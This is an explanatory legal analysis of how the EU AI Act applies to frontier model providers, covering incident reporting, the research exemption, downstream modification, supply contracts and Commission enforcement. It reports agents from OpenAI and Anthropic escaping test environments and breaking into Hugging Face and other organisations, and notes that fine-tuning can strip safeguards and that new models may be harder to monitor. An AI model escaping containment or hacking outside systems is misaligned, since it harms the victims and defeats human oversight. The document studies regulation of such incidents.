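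If Commitment 9 applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to report it within five days of learning that its models were involved. Counting from 20 July, the deadline was 25 July. On 31 July, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials expected more information but did not say whether the companies had sent formal incident reports, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

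Confidential reporting can look like inaction to outsiders. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology companies, complaining that Europe had responded with "silence". The day after the article appeared, the officials revealed that they were in contact with both companies.

The reporting duty already applied in July 2026, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. The Commission has since requested information from both companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to follow.

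### Does the exemption for research and testing apply?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) brought the legal dispute to public attention in October. The companies' best defence rests on two provisions of the Act. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" concerning AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

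IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads the two provisions together as keeping such models outside the Act. The second exclusion is especially useful to a company because a model that is not legally a general-purpose AI model cannot be a systemic-risk model, so the Article 55 duties, including the duty to report incidents, do not apply to it.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, supports this reading. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service.

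The Commission's position comes from an anonymous official, who told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU. If the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into were all outside Europe, and the break-ins had no effect in Europe, the official's reasoning would not apply to those cases.

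According to Euronews, the Commission compares an escaped agent to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether the activity takes place before market placement, not on its effects. The Commission could argue that breaking into another company is not a "testing activity", whatever the agent was supposed to be doing. The agent's developer would answer that an accident during a test is still part of the test.

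Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx notes, but an agent's accidental escape onto real computers fits that category poorly. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic intended to test their models in isolation.

Article 55(1)(b) gives the Commission better support. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. If the exemption covered all development, it would be strange to list development separately. But the word still has a purpose under the companies' reading, because providers continue to develop models that are already on the market and may also have to address, at launch, risks that arose earlier.

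Recital 115, which explains the duties in Article 55, addresses incidents more directly. It says the provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". This is the clearest sign that legislators considered incidents during development. But a recital can only help interpret the Act and cannot override an article, and recital 115 does not mention the exemption in Article 2(8).

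Recital 97 gives the Commission only a weak basis for ignoring the exclusion for research before release. The recital first relieves companies, under certain conditions, of the duties for models they use purely for internal processes. It then states that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which most naturally means that they do not benefit from that relief. The next sentence, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, excludes models used before their placing on the market, and the full recital limits this exclusion to research, development and prototyping.

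The Commission's guidelines support a broader reading, because they treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the guidelines are non-binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to Lexis+, the Commission has also acknowledged in a question-and-answer document that some duties of model providers relate to the development stage. For example, a company may have to notify the Commission of a model before training starts.

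That example shows that Article 2(8) cannot exclude every duty before release, but it does not show which other duties apply. A company could argue that legislators explicitly provided for early notification and would have explicitly covered incidents in testing if they had wanted to.

A single phrase is therefore unlikely to settle the dispute, and no court has yet ruled on it. The *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, a scholarly guide that launched in April 2026 with Chapter V, sets out competing readings where the Act is ambiguous. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026).

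### Released, unreleased and internal models

The exemption applies only before a model is placed on the market, so the outcome may depend on which model caused the incident and when.

The Commission's case is strongest for a model that is already on sale in the EU. If Model B broke into another company's network during a test in November 2027, two months after its launch, the developer could not argue that the model was not yet on the market. If EU customers could already use Sol in July 2026, the same reasoning would apply to its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

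A signatory would have a weak defence if it argued that it was testing a special version without safeguards that no customer could use. The Code treats versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. For risk assessment, it expressly includes the most advanced versions and the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards. It would also be strange if a provider could avoid its duties by removing a model's safeguards before testing it.

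The law is less clear about an unreleased upgrade. Suppose the developer is testing the upgrade of Model B that it plans to release in February 2028. If it made the upgrade by training Model B further, the Commission can argue that both belong to the same lifecycle and that the model is already on the market, while the developer can argue that it has never made the improved version available to anyone. The guidelines support the Commission's position, but a court could disagree with them.

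A successor with its own large pre-training run is a new model. If it breaks into another company before its release, the developer has a strong argument that both Article 2(8) and Article 3(63) apply. The wording of the Act supports this argument, although the Commission could cite recital 115 against it. Even if both articles apply, the developer must still assess the risk of losing control over the successor before releasing it under the Code, and a break-in during testing is important evidence of that risk.

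The three Anthropic incidents would have to be examined separately, because Article 2(8) depends on whether the model had been released at the time of the test. A model may have been unreleased when it broke into a system in April but on sale by July, when Anthropic disclosed the incident.

Some companies use models internally, for example to write code or run experiments, without ever releasing them to customers. In an analysis for the Cambridge Commentary, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that the exemption in Article 2(8) covers only the time before any deployment, external or internal. On this view, the exemption ends when staff start to use a model for their work, even if the company never sells it.

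Apollo Research is less certain about where development stops. One version of its summary places pre-training and post-training before deployment outside the Act. Another mentions only experimentation and planning, and makes the weaker claim that such activities do not by themselves trigger the Act. The difference matters because a model can act on computers during post-training, long before deployment.

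Apollo Research also notes that a company could argue the Act does not cover a model it only uses internally. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The Commission's guidelines, however, count some internal use as placing on the market. Recital 97 suggests where the line might be, because its exemption for internal use excludes processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights.

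Suppose an unreleased successor to Model B manages the servers through which European customers use Model B. It misreads an instruction and deletes a Dutch hospital's records. The Commission would have a good case that the Act applies, because the developer was not testing the successor and the successor's work was arguably essential to a service for customers. If the same model only summarised the minutes of staff meetings in California, it would be hard to connect that use to the EU market.

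An internal model can be as dangerous as one on sale. It may be more capable than any released model, have fewer safeguards and have access to the company's own systems. A law that covered only models on sale would miss these risks. However, a dangerous gap in the Act does not allow the Commission to ignore the Act's limits, and a clear amendment would be a better basis for fines than a broad interpretation of recitals.

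### Whether to report an incident in testing

A company that discovers a break-in by its model has about five days to act, so it cannot wait for a court to settle how far the exemption extends, which may take years. It should report the incident if outsiders have been harmed, and it can say in the report that it does not accept that the Act applies. This is easier because the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

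Reporting also fits the signatories' Commitment 9, which covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". This wording does not settle the legal question, because the Code applies it only to systemic-risk models and the Act's definitions prevail. But OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to sign a code that covers the whole lifecycle and then rely on a narrow definition after an incident.

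The main objection is that companies might test less if every failure led to a report, or run their most realistic tests where no regulator would hear about them. Requiring reports only when outsiders are harmed would answer much of this. A model that breaks out of one test computer and into another inside the same laboratory has harmed nobody, and researchers should be able to study its behaviour without reporting it. Once it enters an outsider's network, the victim needs help and other companies may need a warning.

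According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel's experts told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. Voluntary disclosure does not solve this, because the companies with the weakest monitoring are the least likely to notice incidents.

A company covered by the research exemption may still face other laws. Article 2(8) requires exempt research and testing to comply with the rest of EU law, and courts outside Europe can apply their own countries' laws. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

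## What must companies that adapt or deploy another company's model do?

Most companies that build on a systemic-risk model, or use a product that contains one, have none of the duties in Article 55. A company can take on those duties by heavily retraining the model, or by bringing a model into the EU when its developer has excluded the EU. Other companies may still have duties for their AI systems, and they rely on a model that its provider can change or withdraw.

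### Calling, fine-tuning and retraining a model

A company that uses a model through an API can write long instructions for it and connect it to other software without becoming a provider of the model, because the model's parameters stay the same.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, usually with very little compute. Suppose the software firm in the dental example fine-tunes Model B on 5,000 booking conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and makes three passes through them. The model processes 15 million tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^19 operations by the 6ND formula, a millionth of what Model B's developer used.

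Heavy retraining takes much more compute. A company that has licensed Model B's weights might train the model on another 6 trillion tokens of medical and scientific text, then sell the result to hospitals. The training would take 7.2 × 10^24 operations.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

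| What the company does with Model B | Its own training compute | Share of the original | Does it become a provider of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it through an interface | None | None | No |
| Fine-tunes it on booking conversations | 1.8 × 10^19 | One millionth | Almost certainly not |
| Retrains it on 6 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 | 40% | Yes, on the indicative test |

### The one-third rule

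For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. For Model B, it is 6 × 10^24. Reaching that would require training on about 5 trillion tokens, which would take about 11 days on the 16,000 chips that Model B's developer owns. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

The Commission set the threshold as a share of the original model's training compute because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, one company could completely retrain a small model without reaching it, while another could reach it by making a modest change to a very large model.

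The modifier counts its compute as any other provider does, so it must include the compute used to generate synthetic data that it does not publish. The rule applies only to companies that are independent of the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that if Model B's own developer trains it further, even with a great deal of compute, the result remains the same model.

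Many providers let customers upload data and fine-tune a model without receiving its weights, so it can be unclear who has modified the model. According to the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases, so the original provider might count as the one making the change.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took. If it cannot be expected to know and cannot make an estimate, the guidelines replace the original figure with the legal threshold:

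- For a systemic-risk model, the line is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

A company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model can therefore take on duties it would not otherwise have. For example, a company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 is well below the true threshold of 10^25 but above the fallback threshold. A modifier planning a large training run should ask its supplier for the original model's training compute before it starts.

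### What a new provider owes

A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it has fairly light duties. Its technical documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and published summary of training content have to cover only the data it added. If the company is based outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative in the EU.

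If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too. The new provider must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the new provider must meet the systemic-risk duties in full, while Orrick describes a modifier's duties as limited to the modification.

The guidelines support the fuller reading, because they limit a modifier's duties to its modification only for the documentation, the copyright policy and the summary. A modifier could cite recital 109 of the Act for the narrower reading, because the recital states that limit without mentioning an exception. But the fuller reading also makes more sense in practice. When the hospital version of Model B attacks a test network, its success rate depends on everything it has learned, and nobody can measure the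 risk of the last 6 trillion tokens alone. The company should plan for a complete assessment and try to obtain the original developer's test results, which could save it months.

The original developer keeps its duties when another company retrains its model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both companies may have to comply.

### Models that exclude the EU

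A company can also become the provider of a model without changing it. Suppose an American developer offers a model only in the United States, and a Dutch software firm's American subsidiary builds it into a product that the firm sells in the Netherlands. The Commission would normally treat the American developer as the provider, even though it never dealt with a European customer.

If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including inside other companies' products, the Commission treats the Dutch firm as the model's provider. If the model is also above the systemic-risk threshold, the firm, with perhaps twenty employees, has to evaluate it for biological and cyber risks, probably without access to the weights. The firm should read the licence before it writes any code, and choose another model if it finds such an exclusion.

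### Cheap changes that raise the risk

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Someone with Model B's weights could try to train it to stop refusing harmful requests, using 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each. This would take 6 × 10^18 operations, a millionth of the compute at the one-third threshold, and could recover much of the hacking ability that the developer's safeguards hold back, for very little money. Connecting a model to hacking tools can also make it more dangerous without any training.

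The rule leaves another gap just below the 10^25 threshold. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and its provider has no systemic-risk duties. If another company modifies the model using a further 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the modifier has used less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative test it is not a provider, and neither company has to notify the Commission.

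The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that compute is only an indication and that a modifier becomes a provider whenever it significantly changes the systemic risk, but a small company that relied on the FAQ would have good reason to complain about a fine.

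For now, the original provider has to deal with most of this risk. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Model B's developer can address those effects while it keeps the weights, for example by checking customers' training data and testing each fine-tuned version, but it can do neither after an open-weight release.

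A rule based on behaviour would fit the danger better than a compute threshold, though it would be less predictable. For example, the Commission could treat any company as a provider if it deliberately removes a systemic-risk model's safeguards and offers the result to the public. This would not stop criminals, who will not notify anyone, but it would cover businesses that openly sell or publish such versions.

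### What the original provider must tell companies that build on its model

Article 53(1)(b) requires providers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build the models into AI systems. The Commission expects this documentation to cover:

- the tasks the model is intended for and the uses its provider forbids;
- its architecture, its parameters and the kinds of input and output it handles;
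- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of its training, testing and validation data, and how the provider selected them.

The provider must keep the documentation current and offer it without being asked. Signatories to the Code's Transparency chapter must also answer requests for relevant documentation, generally within 14 days, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*.

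The list is useful for building a product but less useful for judging how dangerous the model is, because it does not include the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. The Commission also lists computing resources under the documentation for authorities, so a company modifying the model may have to negotiate for the compute figure that determines its one-third threshold.

Even complete documentation could not cover every risk because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once another company combines the model with particular tools and deploys it in a particular setting. If the software firm lets its booking assistant cancel appointments without confirmation, it has to test that function itself.

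### Duties for the AI system

The Act regulates AI systems separately from models, so the dental practice and the software firm can have duties even though neither has to assess systemic risk.

Some duties apply to ordinary products. Since 2 August 2026, the provider of a chatbot has had to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. If the booking assistant phones a patient, it has to say that it is an AI system calling for the practice. Both companies must also support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Digital Omnibus makes clear that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

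The duties are much heavier for high-risk systems. According to Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight, train staff, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. They must stop using a system that poses a risk, and some must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. These rules apply to recruitment software from December 2027.

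A deployer can become a provider. Suppose the dental practice is hiring a receptionist and instructs its booking assistant to rank the applicants. The practice has given the system a high-risk purpose, so under Article 25 it takes over the provider's duties for that system. The software firm must then give the practice technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that companies outside high-risk areas may be drawn into other companies' compliance in this way.

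The software firm can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses. Legal 500 notes that excluding those uses in the terms of use will not be enough if the marketing promotes them. The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026.

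### Who should be responsible?

Teichmann proposes four principles for dividing duties along the supply chain: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the dental example, they mostly point to Model B's developer, which chose the training data, can foresee that criminals will misuse the model, earns money from it and employs people who can test it. The dental practice decides whether a receptionist checks the bookings, so it should be responsible for that.

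Responsibility for open models is harder to assign because the principles conflict. Teichmann explains the Act's lighter duties for open models by control: once a developer has released the weights, it cannot supervise their use, so the burden shifts to users. But a developer can easily foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards, and it had full control over the decision to release the weights. This second argument carries more weight under the Act for systemic-risk models, which have no open-source exemption from Article 55.

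Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that dividing the duties is enough, because no company in the chain has all the knowledge it needs. The model's provider has the expertise, while the deployer knows how people use the system. They call this the "many hands problem" and argue that duties to disclose information do not solve it. They also cite American experience in which software companies passed risk management to users who had little practical control over the risks. But they accept that some risks are best dealt with once, in the model. For example, it would be wasteful for every company that builds on Model B to develop its own way to stop it from revealing sensitive training data.

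Their criticism is persuasive for AI agents, where a harmful action may result from a combination of model, tools and permissions that no company tested as a whole. But companies should not all be responsible for every risk. A dental practice required to evaluate cyber risks, for example, would just buy a certificate from a consultant. It is better to leave each duty with the company that can act on it and improve how companies share information. Article 53(1)(b) covers only information that the model's provider passes down the chain, so the contract between provider and customer often has to cover the reporting of problems that the customer discovers and the provider needs to know about.

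### Choosing a model

A company should first consider whether it needs a systemic-risk model. A smaller model can probably handle tasks such as booking dental appointments, and the Commission is less likely to restrict it because of a cyber or biological risk. But a smaller open-source model may come without the documentation required for a systemic-risk model, so the company might have to do more of its own testing.

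A buyer can check in a few minutes whether a supplier has published the required summary of its training content. The AI Office has sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published one, according to Mondaq. If there is no summary, the buyer should ask why before signing.

| What to ask the supplier | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Does the licence exclude the EU? | The buyer could become the model's provider |
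| How much compute did training take? | A third of it is the line for heavy retraining |
| Which uses are forbidden? | The buyer's product may depend on one of them |
| How will we learn of changes to the model or its safeguards? | The buyer may have to repeat its tests |
| What did outside evaluators find? | The standard documentation may not include it |
| How long do you keep usage logs? | Both companies need them to investigate an incident |

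### What to put in the contract

From December 2027, the provider of a recruitment tool or similar high-risk system will need a written agreement with its model supplier. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Legal 500 reports that companies that breach Article 25 risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

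The Act exempts suppliers of some free and open-source components from this requirement, but not suppliers of open-source models. A firm that downloads a model from a public website may therefore need an agreement with a developer it has never dealt with. If the developer will not sign one, the firm should use another model for high-risk work.

Other companies don't need such an agreement, but they would benefit from one that covers incidents. The Code's shortest reporting deadline is two days, and if a customer emails a sales representative on a Friday evening about an attack, the message may not reach the right people until Monday. The contract should name a contact available at all hours, specify which logs each company must preserve, and require the customer to report serious problems within 24 hours. The supplier should promise to warn customers about thefts and failures that affect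 them. Neither company should agree to a confidentiality clause that prevents it from informing the authorities.

The contract also has to allow for the loss of the model. A supplier can reasonably promise six months' notice before it retires an old version, but it can't promise any if it discovers an unacceptable risk or the Commission orders it to restrict or withdraw the model. For those cases, the customer can ask for a refund, the right to end the contract and help moving to another model. It should not insist on heavy damages, because they would give the supplier a reason to keep a dangerous model running.

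### Preparing a fallback

A contract cannot keep a product working after the model it depends on is withdrawn. Models can be withdrawn for reasons other than EU law, as European customers learned in 2026 when American export controls led Anthropic to pull two models.

The software firm could choose a second model from another developer and run the same 500 booking requests through both every three months. It should check which model the alternative product uses, since two products with different names may depend on the same one. The fine-tuning of Model B will not transfer to the replacement, so the firm needs to keep its training conversations, as far as data protection law allows, and use them to fine-tune the second model before an emergency. A simple online form and the practice's telephone number may be enough for a few days.

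Running an open-weight model on its own servers would make the firm less dependent on a supplier. But this would not necessarily protect it against a legal restriction, and the firm would have to maintain and secure the model itself.

Changing models is more complicated for high-risk systems. A recruitment tool that is on the market before December 2027 comes under the Act's full high-risk rules only if its provider significantly changes its design after that date. Replacing the underlying model might well count as such a change, so an emergency switch in 2028 could bring the tool under those rules. The provider should therefore assess any backup model against them in advance.

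## How does the Commission enforce the duties?

Under Article 88 of the Act, the Commission enforces the duties of model providers through the AI Office. It can take these steps:

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | None | Discuss a provider's practices with it informally |
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
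| Model evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it |
| Measures | 93 | Require the provider to comply or add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The enforcement steps become more severe, but the Commission does not have to take every one. For example, it can fine a provider that gives it a false answer, even if it has not tested the provider's model.

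### How a case begins

Technical compliance dialogues are the AI Office's "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They let a provider correct a weakness without a formal decision.

Suppose AI Office staff notice that Model B's developer set only two trigger points for evaluations during training. If they raise this informally, the developer might agree to add more within a week, while a formal case could take years. But outsiders do not learn what was wrong or what the company promised, and a company with something to hide can choose what to reveal.

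The AI Office relies partly on others to point out problems. Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send it a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model appears to pose a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission then decides whether to use its powers. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its full powers began. But according to the European Commission, the panel had only "recently" held its first meeting when that year ended, so it probably did little to fill the enforcement gap.

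According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission has not announced that the meeting led to an alert.

Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider under Article 89(2). The software firm in the dental example could do so if the developer of Model B refused to give it the required documentation. People who work with AI companies can use a secure whistleblower tool. The public can also use a complaint tool, but it covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not the models inside them.

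### Requests for information

According to Mondaq, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the provider has met all its other duties. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching those duties.

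A separate penalty for lying is necessary because the AI Office learns most of what happens inside a company from the company itself. If the Commission could punish only the original breach, a company that had broken the rules could lie to avoid a fine and, if caught, be no worse off than if it had told the truth.

Suppose the AI Office asks the developer of Model B how many times the model has left its test environment. The logs record three escapes, but the developer reports one because an engineer searched only one server. The Commission can fine a provider for negligence as well as intent, so it could fine the developer for a careless wrong answer, even if the mistake was honest and none of the escapes broke any rule. The law firm WSGR therefore advises companies to decide in advance who will answer a request and who will check the answer.

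### Testing the model

Before August 2026, the Commission could test a model only if its developer agreed. The Decoder called this an "uncomfortable truth for Brussels" when OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, and a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP.

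Under Article 92, the Commission can now demand access to a model when the provider's answers are insufficient or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure and allows the Commission to ask for the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, as well as every level of access that the provider's employees have.

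The provider may not obstruct the tests by technical means, and the Commission can set a minimum speed for the connection. If the provider allowed only ten long runs a day, testers who need 300 would take a month. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of what the testers do, because the provider might otherwise learn which tests the Commission uses and prepare its next model for them.

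If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their ties to AI companies, including any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert who does not meet the legal criteria. These rules make the results more credible, but many of the people with the most experience testing frontier models gained it working for the companies that make them.

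### Changes, withdrawal and recall

If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require changes under Article 93. It could tell the developer of Model B to improve its safeguards or to offer the model only to vetted customers. It could also order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which also covers what customers already have.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requires measures. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour. The provider might promise to test every new version against attempts to bypass its safeguards and to send the AI Office the results. The Commission can make this promise binding and declare that no further action is necessary. If the provider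 breaks the promise, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it closed.

Binding promises can reduce a risk much faster than a long case, but only if they are specific enough to check. A promise to "strengthen safeguards", for example, would give the AI Office little to enforce.

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, without waiting for formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. The Commission might use this power if a whistleblower warned the AI Office four days before the launch of Model B that the developer had hidden a failed test.

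A provider might challenge such an order in court. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and the provider could argue that a power to block a launch goes beyond procedure. The Commission should therefore reserve interim measures for cases where it has strong evidence.

### The provider's right to be heard

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, which explain what it thinks the provider did wrong. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus supporting annexes. The Commission may ignore late evidence, but it can extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons.

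The developer can also ask to see the Commission's file. The developer receives all the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. The complete versions normally go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not show them to the developer. This protects other companies whose documents are in the file, but it also means that the developer's own engineers, who know the model best, may be unable to check some of the evidence.

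Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general rules on product surveillance. A provider can also challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Certain steps, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restart the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. A company that deletes its incident records after the five years required by the Code could therefore still face a fine without the evidence it needs to defend itself.

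### How large a fine can be

The Commission calculates the maximum from the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, so sales outside the EU count too.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. The fixed amount is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, such as 5% for a company with a turnover of €300 million. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. The 3% rate is lower than the maximum under the Digital Services Act (6%) or the EU's data protection law (4%).

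These are upper limits, and the actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. A careless mistake in one answer should bring a much smaller fine than years of releasing untested models.

For a large company, losing access to the market could cost more than a fine. If a provider with a turnover of €20 billion earns a quarter of it in the EU, the maximum fine equals about six weeks of its EU sales. An order to withdraw its leading model for six months could cost far more, so the company has a strong reason to offer binding commitments before the Commission issues such an order.

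### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests about three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. On 9 October, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had been asked about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's figure of more than 30 for copyright requests alone is therefore probably the total for both groups.

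Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission had not previously named any company, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also said a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. That is stricter than the Code, which allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough.

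In her opening remarks to the Scientific Panel the same day, Virkkunen said the requests to the most advanced providers covered three topics. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen also mentioned external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She named no companies there but said the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules".

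### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their models. After the companies first told it about the incidents in July, an official left open whether it would "follow up more formally", according to a news agency report carried by Euronext. Since then, the Commission has said little in public, and several important details come from unnamed sources:

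| What is reported | Basis |
|---|---|
| The Commission sent both companies requests for information | Confirmed by the Commission |
| It received their replies and was assessing them in early December | Confirmed by a Commission spokesperson |
| It asked both companies about the break-ins in October | Unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg |
| It sent formal requests because documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient | A report by Euronews, not publicly confirmed |
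| It plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027 | Unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg on 4 December |

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November. The French technology site gives no source for either detail.

The spokesperson said the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

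As of 4 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company. The spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Euronews had reported in October that the EU was "investigating" both companies, which was true in the everyday sense of the word.

The Commission can open proceedings without having found a breach. It would still have to gather evidence, send preliminary findings and consider the company's reply, and it could close the case without a fine. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act taking effect for the largest platforms, but that none of its early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic in 2027 would therefore be unusually quick.

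Apart from the dispute over whether the Act covers testing, the timing of the break-ins could cause difficulties for the Commission. They happened before its power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026, so the companies could argue that it cannot fine them for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a better case if a company had still not corrected an inadequate risk assessment by September, or had answered the requests incompletely. The companies' answers about what they have changed since the incidents could provide such evidence.

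### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

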